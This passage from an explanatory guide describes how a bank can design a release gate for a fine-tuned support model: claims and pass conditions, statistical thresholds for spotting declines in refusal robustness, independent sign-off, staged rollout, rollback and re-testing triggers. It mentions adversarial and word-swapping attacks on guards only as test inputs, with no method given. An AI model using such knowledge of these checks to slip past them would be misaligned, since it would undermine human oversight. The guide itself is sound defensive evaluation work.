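The bank therefore has to design most of its release gate itself. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and another bank might reasonably choose different ones.

The team first specifies exactly what it wants to release: the base weights, adapter, numerical precision, guard, system prompt, temperature and tools. It records a hash of every file. If anyone changes one of these items after testing starts, the team treats the candidate as a new version and reruns the affected tests.

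Next, before seeing any results, the team writes down its claims, the evidence required for each and the condition for passing. Otherwise, it's tempting to move a threshold when the new model narrowly misses it.

| Claim | Evidence | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing listed words doesn't get a toxic message past the guards | Proof for a small second guard, and word-swapping attacks on the large one | Every message in the chosen set has a certificate, and the attacks find no counterexample |
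| The new model refuses harmful requests as reliably as the approved one | Fixed and adaptive attacks on both models, with the same budget | No significant decline in any category |
| Fewer than one answer in a million breaks the bank's rules | Recorded customer requests, then a staged release | No confirmed violation |
| Customers still get useful answers | Ordinary questions, including harmless ones about fraud | Needless refusals rise by at most one percentage point |
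| The model doesn't reveal customers' details | Prompts based on the training conversations | No real name or account number in the answers |
| The live system is the one the bank tested | File hashes and a fixed set of prompts on the production server | Hashes match, and refusals don't fall significantly |

For the first claim, the bank may have to leave many messages out of the chosen set, because only half of the test sentences were certified for the small toxicity model described earlier. It should report the share of messages kept in the set alongside the certificate and explain any drop from month to month.

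### Thresholds that can detect a decline

Suppose the bank tests both the approved model and the new one on 500 harmful requests, 50 in each of ten categories. In each category, it counts the requests on which only the new model fails and those on which only the approved model fails. If the two models are equally robust, each of these failures is equally likely to come from either model.

With ten categories, a 5% chance of a false alarm in each would block an equally good model about 40% of the time. The bank can reduce this to about 5% by allowing only a 0.5% chance per category. But then, in a category where the old model never fails alone, the new model has to fail alone on eight requests before the test blocks the release. If the models are equally good, the chance of eight such results in a row is $0.5^8$, or about 0.4%, which is below the 0.5% limit. The chance of seven is about 0.8%,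 which is above it.

The new model could therefore fail on seven more of the 50 requests and still pass, a decline of 14 percentage points. With 200 requests per category, seven more failures would be a decline of only 3.5 points. The bank should use 200 requests at least for the categories it cares about most, such as fraud and account takeover. For the most serious requests, a person should also review every confirmed failure, even if the difference is not statistically significant.

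Comparing each model only with the previous month's can also miss a gradual decline. If the test can't detect a drop of two points, the model could lose 24 points over a year without ever failing. The bank should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the first version it approved.

### Who signs off

The people who trained the model shouldn't approve it on their own, because they have deadlines to meet and may know which test prompts caused trouble last time. A separate reviewer can rerun part of the test, read a sample of the answers and confirm that the files match. The manager responsible for customer support then makes what Microsoft calls a go or no-go decision.

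The written decision should list every candidate the team tested that month, including those that failed. Otherwise the manager can't tell whether the new model passed easily or was the only one of six to get through.

A manager will sometimes want to release a model that missed a threshold, perhaps because the current one has a worse fault. A strict rule against this could keep the more dangerous model in service. The bank could allow exceptions if a second senior person agrees, the record names the failed test, and the approval expires after a short time. It should not lower the threshold instead, because next month's model would then pass without anyone noticing the exception.

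### Releasing in stages

The bank needs about three million clean answers to support its one-in-a-million claim. A staged release lets it collect most of them from live traffic while limiting the number of customers at risk.

In this example, the bank checks 30,000 answers to recorded requests, then sends the new model 1% of its million daily requests, then 10%, and finally all of them. Each live stage lasts three days. The table assumes that the bank checks every answer and finds no violations. The last column shows the highest number of bad answers a day, at the next level of traffic, that would still be consistent with the evidence so far.

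| Stage | Clean answers in total | Upper limit on the rate, 95% confidence | Bad answers a day still possible in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded requests | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1% of traffic | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 |
| 10% of traffic | 360,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 8 |
| All traffic | 3,360,000 | 1 in 1.1 million | about 1 |

If the bank moved all its traffic to the new model straight after testing it on the recorded requests, the model could give up to 100 bad answers on the first day, based on the evidence so far. If the bank moves traffic in stages, the corresponding number never exceeds eight. But the bank can support its original claim only after the new model has served every customer for about three days, or more than four days if the judge catches 65% of violations.

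A rule of no confirmed violations would also stop some good models. A model that breaks the rules once in 10 million answers would have a 29% chance of failing one of these stages. If the bank decides in advance to tolerate one violation, it needs about 4.7 million answers, and the same model would pass 92% of the time. The bank could still stop the release immediately for a severe violation, such as helping someone empty another person's account.

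The stages take nine days, which is practical if the bank retrains monthly. If it retrained every week, it would replace each model before finishing the test. The bank should assign whole conversations to one model or the other at random, because results from volunteers or its own staff might not represent other customers. The bank also can't learn much from the limits in the table about attackers, who may start looking for weaknesses as soon as they notice a new version.

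### Rollback and new checks

The bank needs to be able to return to the previous version within minutes, so it has to keep the old adapter together with the guard, system prompt and settings it used. The old adapter with the new prompt would be another untested combination. The on-call engineer should have authority to switch back without waiting for the people who approved the release. Practising the switch before it's needed is also worthwhile.

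If the model is hosted, the old version may be unavailable when the bank needs it. Azure deletes a fine-tuned model's deployment after 15 days without requests. The model itself remains, but the bank has to deploy it again before using it. The bank can prevent this delay by sending the old version a few test prompts each day. The old version may also no longer exist once the provider retires the base model, so the bank should approve a replacement well before that date.

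Switching back to the old model doesn't fix conversations already under way. The faulty model's answers would still be part of the old model's input, and its new answers might rely on them. The bank could end those conversations and ask customers to start again. If the model has a tool for moving money, the engineer should turn that tool off first, and staff should then review the transactions it made.

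Rollback helps only if the old version doesn't have the same fault. When someone discovers a successful attack, the bank should try it on both versions before switching. If both fail, a temporary filter or a handover to human staff would be safer than rolling back.

Retraining and changes to the live system require new checks, as explained earlier, but other events should trigger them too:

| Event | What the bank should do |
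|---|---|
| Researchers publish a new attack | Run it against the live system and adapt it to the bank's defences |
| A customer receives a confirmed harmful answer | Search for variations of the request and decide whether to roll back |
| The judge changes | Use it to rate stored answers from the approved model, and have people check a sample |
| The supplier announces the end of a base model | Choose a replacement and run the whole gate again |
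| The bank wants to use the model for a new purpose, such as lending | Write new claims and check which laws apply before any testing |

A new judge is easy to overlook because customers still get the same model. But a stricter judge could double the measured rate of harmful answers, and a more lenient one could let a worse model pass. The bank can separate a change in the judge from a change in the model by rating the same stored answers with both the old judge and the new one.
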